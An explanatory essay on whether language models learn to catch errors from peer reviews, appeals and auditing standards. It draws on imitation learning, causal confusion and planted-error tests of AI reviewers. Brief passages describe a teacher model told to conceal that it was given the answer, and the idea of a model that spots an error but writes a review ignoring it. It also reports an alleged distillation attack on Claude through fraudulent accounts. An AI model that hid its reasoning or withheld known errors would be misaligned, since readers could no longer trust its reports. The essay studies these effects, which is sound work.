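# Do Language Models Learn to Catch Errors from Peer Review, Case Law and Professional Standards?

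## What is the difference between an institution's published output and its way of catching errors?

Peer review, appeals and professional standards are ways of finding mistakes in other people's work. A scientific journal asks outside experts to criticise a paper before it appears. A party who loses in court can ask a higher court to review the decision. Accountants and engineers follow written rules, which inspectors can use to check their work. These institutions also publish a great deal of text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that includes scientific papers, laws and technical standards. The question is whether a model learns from this material how to check work, or only how to write in the same style.

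An invented example shows the difference. A paper reports a survey of 200 nurses, each of whom picked one main reason for leaving a job. The table gives the four reasons as 38, 27, 21 and 18 per cent. A reviewer adds the figures and gets 104. Rounding to whole numbers cannot explain this, because it changes each figure by at most half a point and the total by at most two. The reviewer confirms in the methods section that each nurse could give only one answer, and reports the error. The authors check their data, find that 68 of the 200 nurses chose the first reason, and change 38 to 34.

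A second reviewer writes a fluent page about the same paper, saying that the sample is small, the discussion should engage more with earlier work, and the limitations deserve their own paragraph. These criticisms may all be fair, but the reviewer never adds up the numbers in the column.

### How the three institutions catch errors

In peer review, the checkers are experts from outside the journal's staff who typically volunteer their time. A journal usually asks at least two of them to look at each manuscript, according to the Council of Science Editors' *Reviewer Roles and Responsibilities*. They have no single rulebook and rely mostly on what they know of the field and its methods. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) encourages editors to examine the study's protocol and its plan for statistical analysis, and some journals want an independent statistician to analyse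 the data from a clinical trial. A reviewer who finds a fault can only report it. The editor decides what to do, and under ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* has no obligation to follow the reviewers' advice, whether favourable or unfavourable.

Some errors surface only after publication. ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control* tells journals to publish a notice detailing the change, post a new version of the article and archive the old ones. It lists miscalculation as one source of errors that can spread through a whole article. If the 38 had been published, a correction would probably have been enough. An error that invalidates the paper's conclusions may require retraction.

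Courts of appeal differ in that somebody has to complain first. According to U.S. Courts, the website of the American federal judiciary, the losing party in a federal case files a notice of appeal and has to show that the trial court made a legal error that affected its decision. Normally a panel of three judges reviews the trial record and written arguments from both sides, without new evidence or witnesses. The panel will generally overturn a finding of fact only if it was "clearly erroneous". If the panel finds an error that mattered, it can reverse the decision or send the case back to the trial court, and it usually gives its reasons in a written opinion. The English civil rules in *Part 52 Appeals* are similar. An appeal is normally a review of the lower court's decision, and it succeeds if that decision was wrong, or unjust because of a serious irregularity.

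The judges check decisions against legislation and precedent, meaning earlier decisions in similar cases. Lower courts must follow the higher courts of their own jurisdiction, and a court normally follows its own past decisions. A judge can avoid a precedent by distinguishing it, which means pointing to a difference in the facts or the law. Precedents can also be wrong. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, lists what the Supreme Court has considered before overruling one of its constitutional decisions: how good the reasoning was, whether lower courts can apply the rule, how the decision fits with related ones, whether the understanding of the facts has changed, and who has come to rely on the decision. The Court has never given a complete list of these factors or explained how it weighs them, which makes its overrulings hard to predict.

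An error of law is often less clear-cut than an error of arithmetic. In an abstract that appears in the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog post *Seeing the Error of Their Ways* (2009), the legal scholar Chad Oldfather argues that judges often have to make law rather than find it, so in many cases the idea of a trial court's "error" has little meaning. Oldfather would treat an appeal as a second dispute between the parties, about how the trial court handled the first one. If that is right, some legal cases have no correct answer that a person or a machine could check a decision against.

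Professional standards are rules that say how members of a profession should do their work. Auditing is a useful example because it has two layers of checking. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator of such auditors, then inspects some of the audits. PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* sets out the steps:

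1. Inspectors choose which audits to examine, partly at random and partly by risk. The audit firm has no say.
2. They read the work papers, which are the auditor's own record of the audit, and interview the people who did it.
3. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm. If they still suspect one afterwards, they send a written comment form, and the firm may reply.
4. The Board decides whether the deficiency belongs in its inspection report.

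The inspectors do not aim to find every fault, and some of what they find never becomes public. If the Board criticises a firm's quality control system and the firm fixes the problem to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months, that part of the report stays confidential.

### Output, procedure and trace

An institution's *published output* is the text it releases. Its *checking procedure* is the steps someone takes to find an error and establish that it is one. A *correction trace* is a record that shows a mistake, its discovery and its repair in order.

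| | Published output | Checking procedure | Correction trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | The accepted paper, with a table that adds up to 100 | Adding the column, then ruling out rounding and multiple answers | The first draft, the comment about the 104, and the corrected table |
| Appeal and precedent | The appeal court's opinion | Comparing the challenged ruling with the trial record, the statute and earlier cases, then asking whether the error affected the result | The trial judgment, the opinion that finds the fault, and the new ruling after the case goes back |
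| Auditing standards | The auditor's opinion on the accounts | Comparing the figures with the evidence behind them | The work papers, the inspectors' comment form, the firm's reply, and the extra audit work |

An institution can produce its usual output without carrying out the checks meant to catch errors. The PCAOB (2024) reported that in about 40% of the company audits its inspectors reviewed in 2022, the auditor had issued an opinion without obtaining enough evidence to support it. The inspectors pick some audits because they look risky, so the share across all audits may well be lower. Similarly, the ICMJE warns of "predatory" journals that accept nearly everything and claim to perform peer review but do not. A collection of published texts will therefore include some that appear to have been checked but were not.

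Checking can also happen without leaving any sign in the public record. A reader who has only the published version of the nurses' paper sees 34, 27, 21 and 18, which add up to 100. The draft, the reviews and the authors' replies may well survive, since ICMJE wants journals to keep them for at least three years, but it also tells editors not to publish reviewers' comments unless both reviewer and author agree. *Nature* now publishes the reviewers' reports and the authors' responses alongside every research paper it accepts, for papers submitted from 16 June 2025, as its publisher announced in *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025). Rejected papers, which presumably contain many of the worst errors, stay out of view. Even an open file on the nurses' paper would contain only the first reviewer's finding that the column in the draft sums to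 104, because the reviewer did the addition mentally.

Other institutions publish a shorter record of the errors they catch, as official corrections. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) examined whether these corrections reach the public datasets that developers use to train models. One of them changed the French text of a 2002 EU directive, which had required certain records to be kept for "at least one year", to "at least two years". A correction like this shows the mistake and the repair, but not how anyone noticed the mistake. Most corrections also don't reach the training data. In one legal dataset, 1,989 of the 2,082 errors that Gracia could test (95.5%) remained uncorrected. A dataset of scientific papers held about 12,200 that journals had since retracted, and it didn't mention the retraction for 79% of them.

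Gracia also showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 legal passages, side by side, and asked which applied. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. When each passage carried its date and a label marking the correction, the four larger models chose correctly in 99–100% of cases. This is weak evidence about whether the models can check for errors, because anyone can check a total by adding up the column, but nothing in a sentence about keeping records shows whether the right period is one year or two. The study as a whole also calls for caution because a single AI model did nearly all of the reading and classifying, and Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool.

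### How developers train a language model

Training starts with prediction. The model receives some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. The training software compares this with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) so that the actual token becomes more likely. The quantity it tries to reduce is the loss:

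loss = −log p(next token | text so far)

Suppose the training data includes the first reviewer's report, and the model has reached the words "the percentages in the table sum to". The next token is "104". The loss is about 3.9 if the model gave that token a probability of 2%, and about 0.7 if it gave it 50%. The formula does not depend on how the model arrived at its probability, which is one reason the texts may not determine the procedure behind them.

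The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this first stage, pre-training, as exposure to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Developers then refine the model, mainly in two ways. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which they train it further on a smaller set of example texts that it learns to reproduce. If the examples are peer reviews, this training gives the second reviewer's page the same weight as the first reviewer's report, unless somebody filters that page out.

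In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on how the attempts are scored. If a review earns points for reporting the 104, training encourages the model to add up the column. If the points come from people who prefer polished, thorough-sounding reviews, the second reviewer's page could score higher. A single score for a whole answer also gives the model little information. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains that a model that gets a maths problem wrong learns that its answer was wrong, but not where the mistake was. Process supervision, which scores each step of the reasoning, is one attempt to fix this.

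### On-policy errors and distribution shift

An *on-policy error* is a mistake the model makes itself, as opposed to a human reviewer's mistake that ended up in its training data. (Here, "policy" means a model's way of choosing what to do next.) Suppose a model reviewing the nurses' paper wrongly writes that the four percentages sum to 100, as they should. It then has to continue from its own false sentence. Its training data may contain no review in which the reviewer makes a mistake like that, then notices it and takes it back.

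Researchers call the underlying problem exposure bias. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) defines it as training a model only on reference sequences when, in use, the model has to build on its own predictions. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) points out that once the model departs from the reference text, it may be working in contexts its training never covered. One mistake can then lead to others. Thinking Machines Lab compares learning from a stronger model's text to watching a chess grandmaster play excellent moves in positions a novice rarely reaches. The practical importance of this problem is less certain. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that well-tuned training on text written by stronger models could match training on the student model's own attempts.

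On-policy errors are one cause of a broader problem, *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on. The subject matter can also change. A model trained on reviews of medical papers might be used to check a city budget, where the figures are in dollars and the error is in the total. Or it might be used to check a survey that let nurses tick several reasons, where the percentages can correctly add up to 104. Flagging that total as an error would be a false alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related "evaluation gap", in which AI systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in real-world conditions.

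### Two simple answers

One simple view is that a model trained on what these institutions publish learns to catch errors. Someone who can add is more likely to predict what the first reviewer will write than someone who can't, so training a model to predict well also pushes it to learn the steps behind the text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this view some general support. It says models discover "abstract features" during training that help them make sense of new inputs. Its example is a model that has read enough 19th-century romantic poetry to recognise new poems in that style and write more of them, but it isn't obvious that checking a table is the same sort of skill.

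The other simple answer is that the model learns what a review sounds like. It can predict most sentences in most reviews from tone, structure and the usual complaints, without checking anything. Thinking Machines Lab cites research in which models trained to imitate a stronger model learned its style and confidence, but not necessarily its accuracy. The parallel is loose, because those models were copying another model's answers rather than human reviews.

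The two answers lead to different expectations about how a model will review a table that no reviewer has seen. Suppose a column of percentages in an engineering report sums to 93 when it should sum to 100. A model that has learned to check should report the error, and should report none if the column sums correctly. A model that has learned only how reviews sound would write much the same review in both cases, probably with a remark about the sample size.

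## Can a checking procedure be recovered from the texts it leaves behind?

A model can learn checking from published texts only if those texts contain enough information about how people check. The finished version of the nurses' paper contains very little, since nothing in it indicates that the draft had a wrong total. Some people think a model can work out the missing steps anyway, because predicting such texts well eventually requires them. Others reply that a model could predict the same texts about equally well in many ways, most of which involve no checking.

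### What the published record leaves out

The biologist Peter Medawar (1963), in *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, argued that papers give a false picture of how scientists think, even when their data are real. A typical biology paper presents its results as though the researchers had no idea what they would find, and leaves interpretation to the discussion section. In Medawar's account, scientists start with a guess about the outcome and use it to decide which experiments are worth doing and which observations matter. The paper leaves out this guess, and usually the earlier guesses that failed. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Why science needs to talk about failure*, makes the related complaint that research culture rewards only success, although breakthroughs often come from experiments that go wrong.

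Medawar's criticism was about discovery, and his talk is more encouraging about checking. He treats having an idea as a matter for psychology but testing one as a strictly logical process, and he doesn't object to the methods section. Adding up a column of percentages is part of testing, but choosing to check that column, out of all the numbers in the paper, is closer to having an idea.

Published texts also leave out most of the errors that someone caught before publication. Authors and co-authors find mistakes in their drafts, and most of what reviewers find stays in the journal's files. Checks that found nothing are even harder to see. Suppose a reviewer adds up the columns in a paper with twenty tables, finds one wrong total and reports it. A model trained on the review gets an example of that complaint, but not the nineteen cases where the same check found no error, which would teach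 it when not to complain.

Some of the skill may never be written down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face in a crowd, for example, but can't explain how. An experienced reviewer may likewise suspect that a result is too clean well before finding a reason.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He reported that no team had succeeded by working from written sources alone. The successful teams had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Reviewing is a more favourable case, because a reviewer works mainly with words and numbers, which a model can also read. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins distinguished between kinds of unwritten knowledge. Some goes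 unwritten only because nobody has bothered to write it down, or because people want to keep it secret. Other knowledge depends on having a human body or on living among a particular group of people. A model may find the first kind in some other text, but the second is harder to recover.

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) distinguishes knowing *that* something is true from knowing *how* to do something. Ryle rejected the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then applying it. People can choose a rule well or badly, so choosing one would require another rule, and so on without end. A person who can recite a journal's reviewing checklist may therefore be a poor reviewer. But Ryle's argument also suggests that it matters less if rules are missing from the texts. People learn how to do things largely by practising and being corrected, and training changes a model's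 behaviour directly rather than giving it rules to consult. Published texts, however, mostly lack a record of that practice.

### Records that do show corrections

Some records preserve more of the checking process. When a journal or conference publishes the original submission, the reviews and the authors' replies, a reader can see the mistake, the complaint and the repair in sequence. Wikipedia stores every saved version of an article, and version-control programs such as Git do the same for software, usually with a short note on each change. When an appeal court reverses a ruling, it describes what the trial judge decided and explains what was wrong with it, although the appeal judges may leave some of their motives out of the opinion.

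Even these records are incomplete. A review file begins when the authors submit the paper, so it misses whatever they fixed beforehand. Git keeps only the versions a programmer chose to save, and courts of appeal hear only the cases somebody appeals. The records also tend to give the finding without the search that led to it, as an open file on the nurses' paper would. Correction traces may still be better training material than finished texts, and researchers can test this by training models on each.

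### The argument from prediction

The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known argument that models can learn more than the texts show in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Whoever made the list only had to multiply. A model processes the text from left to right, so it must factor each product to predict what comes next, which is much harder than multiplying when the numbers are large. Predicting a text can thus take more ability than writing it did. The results section of a scientific paper is a more ordinary example, because the model has to predict results that the scientists only had to record.

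Applied to peer review, the argument is that training pushes a model towards adding up the nurses' table, because that is the surest way to predict the "104" in the reviewer's report. Training also pushes the model to predict which errors careless reviewers will miss. Yudkowsky compares this to an actress who knows a person well enough to foresee their mistakes and can play them without being equally error-prone. By the same reasoning, a model could detect a bad total and still write a review that ignores it, because most reviewers would have ignored it.

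Commenters on the post objected that a prediction task does not have to produce a system that works by modelling the writer. Yudkowsky agreed with a narrower reading, that the task keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. That claim is about what would lower the loss. Whether training finds it is a separate question, and Yudkowsky accepts that GPT obviously won't factor the product of two large primes.

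Learning to check can also reduce the loss only slightly. In the earlier example, the model gave "104" a probability of 2%, so learning to add can reduce the loss on that token by at most 3.9. Averaged over a 500-token review, that is less than 0.008 per token. A better grasp of how reviewers phrase things might reduce the loss much more, at least at first, perhaps by 0.1 on every token, or 50 over the whole review. The model would probably learn addition from other texts anyway, such as invoices and school exercises, but the review could teach it the habit of applying addition to tables.

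To check the table, the model must also have it in context when predicting the review. If the training data stores papers and reviews as separate documents, the model has to predict what follows "the percentages in the table sum to" without seeing the percentages. Even a perfect training process would then teach it only to guess which totals reviewers tend to complain about, not how to check them.

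### Evidence that models learn procedures from text

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) looked for the training documents that influenced a model's answers. The researchers gave two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (weights), 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones each. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. For a sample of 5 million documents, the researchers used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a document counted slightly more in training. They used estimates because removing each document and retraining the model to see what changes would take too much computation for millions of documents.

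The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They almost never contained the answers to the mathematical questions, even when those answers were elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced a model's answer to one slope question tended to influence its answers to others with different numbers. Documents that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or as a formula, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. The models seemed to be using a method rather than retrieving an answer.

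The sample was a small part of the training data, so the most influential documents may lie outside it. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is unlikely to overturn the result, partly because the pattern was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. They also found that some of the similarity between questions came from how the models laid out their steps. The shared influence was mostly limited to questions of the same type, and documents that helped with slopes had no consistent effect on questions of another type.

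Many of the influential documents stated the method outright. One was JavaScript code that subtracts the coordinates and divides. A peer review that mentions a total of 104 contains no such instructions. The study supports the idea that a model can learn to check a table from a textbook that explains how, but it leaves open whether a model can infer the method from reports of its results. Models may not always need to make that inference, since they train on textbooks as well as reviews. A related proposal is to teach procedures first. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that starting a model on abstract, structured data improved its later training on ordinary material in several domains.

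Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a web page as the compressed result of somebody's thinking and try to restore the missing steps. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write out the background knowledge and reasoning behind passages of mathematical text, then trained a much smaller model on the passages with these additions. The smaller model scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7% after training on the raw text and 19.4% after training on step-by-step paraphrases. This is fairly good evidence that a reader who knows some mathematics can recover useful steps from a finished text, though some of the gain presumably came from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge. The small model could also improve over at least three rounds of writing the additions itself, but it needed examples to start from.

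The result for software is less impressive. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, argue that a finished program leaves out the planning and debugging that produced it. They had a language model simulate the development of about 300,000 real projects, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the simulations. Training on the simulations instead of the raw code raised the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 34.8% to 37.2%, but lowered its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 61.9% to 61.0%. The researchers replaced each file the simulated programmer wrote with the real finished version, so the simulations contain plans and reasons but apparently no faulty first drafts to repair. This may have limited what the model could learn about errors.

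### Many habits fit the same texts

The main argument against recovery is underdetermination, meaning the same data can fit several rules that disagree about cases outside the data.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 reviews, each of a different machine-learning paper, complain about weak baselines. A baseline is an existing method that researchers compare with their own, and a weak one makes the new method look better than it is. A model that always writes this complaint matches 60% of the reviews without detecting weak baselines, because it writes the complaint whether the baselines are weak or strong.

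Now suppose that exactly 500 of the papers really have weak baselines, and that reviewers are swayed by something easier to see, a short results table:

| | Short table | Long table |
|---|---|---|
| Weak baselines | 400 papers, 400 complaints | 100 papers, 50 complaints |
| Adequate baselines | 200 papers, 150 complaints | 300 papers, no complaints |

Three models could each learn a different habit from these reviews. The last column of the next table gives each model's average loss on predicting whether a review will complain, assuming it has learned the right probabilities for the cues it uses. The model that uses no cues gives a complaint a 60% chance every time, so it complains in every review if it always writes the more likely option.

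| What the model goes by | Agreement with the reviews | Weak papers flagged | Adequate papers flagged | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Length of the table | 90% | 80% | 40% | 0.32 |
| Strength of the baselines | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0.47 |

The model that judges baselines by the length of the table predicts the reviews better than the one that judges them correctly. A developer who chose between the two by their agreement with human reviewers would choose the wrong one. The difference would show up in a field where every paper has long tables, because the first model would never object to the baselines there.

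The prediction argument still partly holds here. A model that used both facts would lower the loss to 0.18, so training continues to reward learning about the baselines even after the model has found the shortcut. But if asked for the most likely review of each paper, this better model would complain about all 200 adequate papers with short tables, because the reviewers did so three times out of four. Like Yudkowsky's actress, it would have the information needed for an accurate review but still write an inaccurate one. Its developers would need some further training or instruction to get an accurate review.

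### Causal confusion

Something similar happens in imitation learning, which trains a program to do what an expert did in the same situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to drive from recordings showing the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the program learns to brake when the light is on. This works on the recordings, but on the road the light comes on only after the program brakes, so the car doesn't stop for pedestrians. A program trained without the dashboard in view has to rely on the road, and it drives better.

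De Haan and colleagues then produced the effect in experiments with several simple control tasks and video games, adding a display of the expert's previous action to the program's input. In the game Pong, the program with this addition was better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings it had not trained on, but scored lower when it played. They also point to earlier results from a simulated car. The driving program again predicted the recordings better when it was given the car's recent path, but it had about 6.5 collisions on average, compared with 3.4 without that information.

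In these experiments, the worse program did better on examples held out from training, even though testing on such examples is the usual safeguard against false learning. A low loss on unseen reviews could mislead in the same way if those reviews share the patterns of the training reviews.

Their remedy is to intervene, either by switching the brake light on or off by hand and seeing whether the expert brakes, or by letting programs that rely on different cues try the task and comparing their scores. In several of the tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to close most of the gap. A collection of old reviews doesn't allow this, because researchers can no longer ask the reviewers what they would have written if the column had summed to 100. But they can make the same change to a paper and show the model the changed paper.

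Seven years later the problem still has no general solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists other cases, including a driving program that learned that a stopped car stays stopped and programs that repeat their previous action. Each has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another. Some researchers blame distribution shift rather than causal confusion. Guo and colleagues studied a small module that had to learn corrections to a robot's movements from a human operator. When the module received the robot's planned movement as an input, the easiest solution was to cancel that movement and learn the whole task from scratch, and they proved that more data would not change this. They removed that input, and with two hours of human data the robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket rose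 from 10.0% to 53.3%. That fix depended on knowing which input was misleading, but a scientific paper gives a model far more cues, and nobody has a list of them.

### Style without accuracy

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found a version of the problem in language models. They fine-tuned smaller, openly available models on a broad set of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The imitators had picked up the form of the answers. When ChatGPT used a list, the model without fine-tuning also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitator. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

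But accuracy fell. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the model with 13 billion parameters scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The second reviewer of the nurses' paper writes in much the same way, fluently but with substance missing. Narrow imitation worked much better. The same model scored 27 after training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of the test. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly draws out what a model already knows, and that broad imitation would need far more, and more varied, data.

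AI companies now appear to consider imitation on that scale worthwhile. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The main dataset in the 2023 study had fewer than 100,000 examples. The accusation comes from a competitor, and it shows that the rivals valued the outputs, but not what their models learned.

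Recent experiments on what student models learn have given mixed results. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a student on mathematics alone, using a small specialist model as a guide, and the student's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 38.9 to 56.5. The specialist scored only 51.8, so the student is very unlikely to have just copied the surface of the specialist's output. In that method, however, the student learns from its own attempts instead of reproducing finished texts. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) measured how closely models track the difficulty that problems have for people. The correlation was 0.64 for the teacher, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For the students, it fell from 0.53 in their base models to 0.34 after distillation from reasoning models. The study concludes that the students failed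 to take on the teacher's way of reasoning.

*CoTranslator* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Medawar's complaint. It compares two ways of getting a teacher model to write worked solutions for a student model. In the forward method, the teacher sees only the question, and the researchers keep the solutions that reach the right answer. In the backward method, the teacher also receives the answer and writes reasoning that leads to it, with an instruction to conceal that it was given the answer. The backward method uses fewer resources, but the teacher may justify the answer without deriving it. One student with 8 billion parameters averaged 35.6% on six mathematics tests after learning from the forward solutions and 28.7% after learning from the backward ones.

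A scientific paper or a judgment resembles the backward solution, since its author usually writes it after settling on the conclusion. The comparison is imperfect because a paper's author has normally done the work, while the teacher model may never have solved the problem. Tang and colleagues also found that some of the loss is reversible. They trained another model on about 35,700 pairs of backward and forward solutions to the same problems, then used it to rewrite the full set of about 285,500 backward solutions. The student's score rose to 30.5%, and a smaller student did as well as it had with real forward solutions. A small set of genuine working records might therefore help a model make better use of a much larger set of finished texts, though Tang and colleagues didn't test this with papers or judgments.

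### Four tests of having the procedure

Published texts can't show which habit a model has learned, so a test has to use cases where the habits lead to different results. The model doesn't need to describe its method. Ryle held that know-how is the ability to perform well across varied circumstances, and a description may be something else the model has learned to write. Four tests follow from the failures above.

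1. *The output changes when someone inserts an error, and stays the same when only the wording changes.* Take the corrected nurses' table and change 34 back to 38. The review should now report the total of 104. Restore the 34, rephrase the caption and reorder the rows, and the report should disappear. This is the equivalent of switching the brake light by hand. In the example of the baselines, replacing a strong baseline with a weak one leaves the table the same length, so the model that measures tables would miss it. Splitting a long table into two short ones would make that model complain about nothing.

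2. *The model raises few false alarms on clean documents.* Suppose 50 papers out of 1,000 contain a bad total. A model finds 45 of them, which sounds good, but also flags 10% of the other 950. It then makes 140 reports, of which 45 are right, or about one in three, and somebody has to look into them all. This test is harder to run than it seems because published papers contain errors that nobody has found yet. An apparent false alarm may be a discovery, so the examiners have to look at each one or use documents they have checked with unusual care.

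3. *The model handles unfamiliar errors and fields.* A spreadsheet formula that flags any column of percentages that doesn't sum to 100 would do well on the nurses' table. It would also flag the survey in which nurses could tick several reasons and the total of 104 was correct, and it would miss a wrong unit or a misquoted statute. A model should know when the check applies, and should cope with kinds of mistake that its training data did not label for it. With models that have read much of the internet, it is difficult to be sure that anything is unfamiliar. Newly written documents with newly invented errors are the safest choice.

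4. *The model catches its own errors.* Have the model produce the table or the analysis itself, collect the cases in which it goes wrong, and ask it to check the work without hinting that there is a mistake. The driving programs that repeated their previous action are a reason to test this separately, and so is the shortage of published texts in which a writer takes back a mistake. Examiners can also put the same error into a document that appears to come from someone else. If the model catches it there and misses it in its own work, it has the check but doesn't apply it to itself.

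## Do models trained on peer reviews find errors in papers?

Researchers can test a reviewer by putting mistakes into a sound paper and counting how many the reviewer reports. Medical journals tested human reviewers this way well before anyone tested language models. Their results matter here because a model trained on reviews learns from what human reviewers write.

### How many planted errors people find

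Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) altered three reports of randomised medical trials so that each contained nine major errors, and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* gives the number of reviewers as 607. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, each paper had between 418 and 522 reviewers, who spotted an average of 2.6 to 3 of the nine errors. In an earlier experiment, Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper, and the average reviewer commented on two. Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had enough to recommend rejection, so these figures could understate what they were able to find.

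*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, pooled four randomised trials with 616 human reviewers who received workshops, self-study packages, mentoring or feedback from editors. The training had no measurable effect on the quality of their reports, but the results varied a lot between trials and the estimate was imprecise.

A model that imitated the *BMJ* reviewers perfectly would therefore find at most a third of the major errors. If a model finds clearly more than that, it has probably learned something beyond what reviewers usually write.

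### A test with 357 planted errors

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026) tested a model tuned on reviews and several general-purpose models on the same planted errors. They planted the errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review). All 30 appeared after the models' training data ended, so the originals could not have been in that data.

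They made four versions of each paper. One was a clean copy, for measuring false alarms. Each of the other three contained four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics, and one of a more general kind, such as a conclusion that contradicts the abstract. The errors came in three grades, which the numerical ones illustrate:

- *Subtle.* The abstract gives the upper end of a range as 0.35, but the body of the paper says 0.34.
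- *Clear.* The paper claims a speedup of about 200 times, from 13 hours to 6 minutes. Dividing 13 hours by 200 gives about 4 minutes.
- *Blatant.* The paper says that 40% of the possible cases are physically inadmissible and the remaining 75% are acceptable.

The last of these is the nurses' table in another field, with a total of 115%.

A language model wrote the errors, and a program rejected edits that failed basic checks. A panel of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then voted on whether each review had identified each error. For the astrophysics papers, the Anthropic model on the panel had also written the errors. For one paper, a member of the team judged the same cases without seeing the votes and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132. In the other five, the panel had counted a detection that the team member rejected, so the reported detection rates may be slightly too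 high.

The review-tuned model was OpenReviewer-8B, which Idahl and Ahmadi (2025) made by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, two large machine-learning conferences. It found 2 of the 177 errors in astrophysics (1.1%) and 3 of the 180 in machine learning (1.7%), the field its training reviews came from. It missed every numerical error in the astrophysics papers, including the 115% figure.

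OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, found 61.3% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81.1% in machine learning papers when it had detailed instructions for checking a paper. That comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenReviewer-8B, which received only its usual request to fill in a conference review form. But GPT-5.5 still did far better than OpenReviewer-8B when given a single sentence asking for a referee report, finding 60.5% in astrophysics and 63.9% in machine learning.

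OpenReviewer-8B found fewer than 5% of even the blatant errors, while the three strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtle ones.

### When only the instructions change

Zubeldia and colleagues also gave the same model different instructions. The shortest instructions were the one-sentence request for a referee report. A 471-word checklist named the four kinds of error and gave a brief example of each. The longest instructions ran to 5,946 words and explained in detail how to check citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency. The table shows the percentage of errors found, with astrophysics first and machine learning second.

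| | One sentence | Checklist | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 / 63.9 | 68.9 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 / 43.9 | 52.5 / 65.9 | 53.3 / 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 / 11.1 | 20.9 / 48.9 | 37.3 / 51.1 |
| Claude Code | 28.8 / 34.4 | 53.1 / 66.7 | 61.0 / 73.3 |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets a Claude model open files, run code and work through a task in several steps. Here it ran on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same tools in every condition, but the full instructions raised its score by 32 points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning.

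The logs of the astrophysics runs show that Claude Code just read the paper and wrote its report when given the one-sentence request. With the full instructions, it typically worked through nine steps, and it wrote and ran 21 longer Python scripts across the whole set of papers to check calculations. It found 91% of the numerical errors, more than any other system in the test.

Claude Code must already have been able to do the arithmetic and programming for these checks, since the instructions didn't change its weights. But it didn't run the checks when asked for a referee report. This fits Yudkowsky's comparison with an actress, who can play a character's mistakes without sharing them. Most referees don't write a program to check a table, so a model that produces a typical report is unlikely to write one either.

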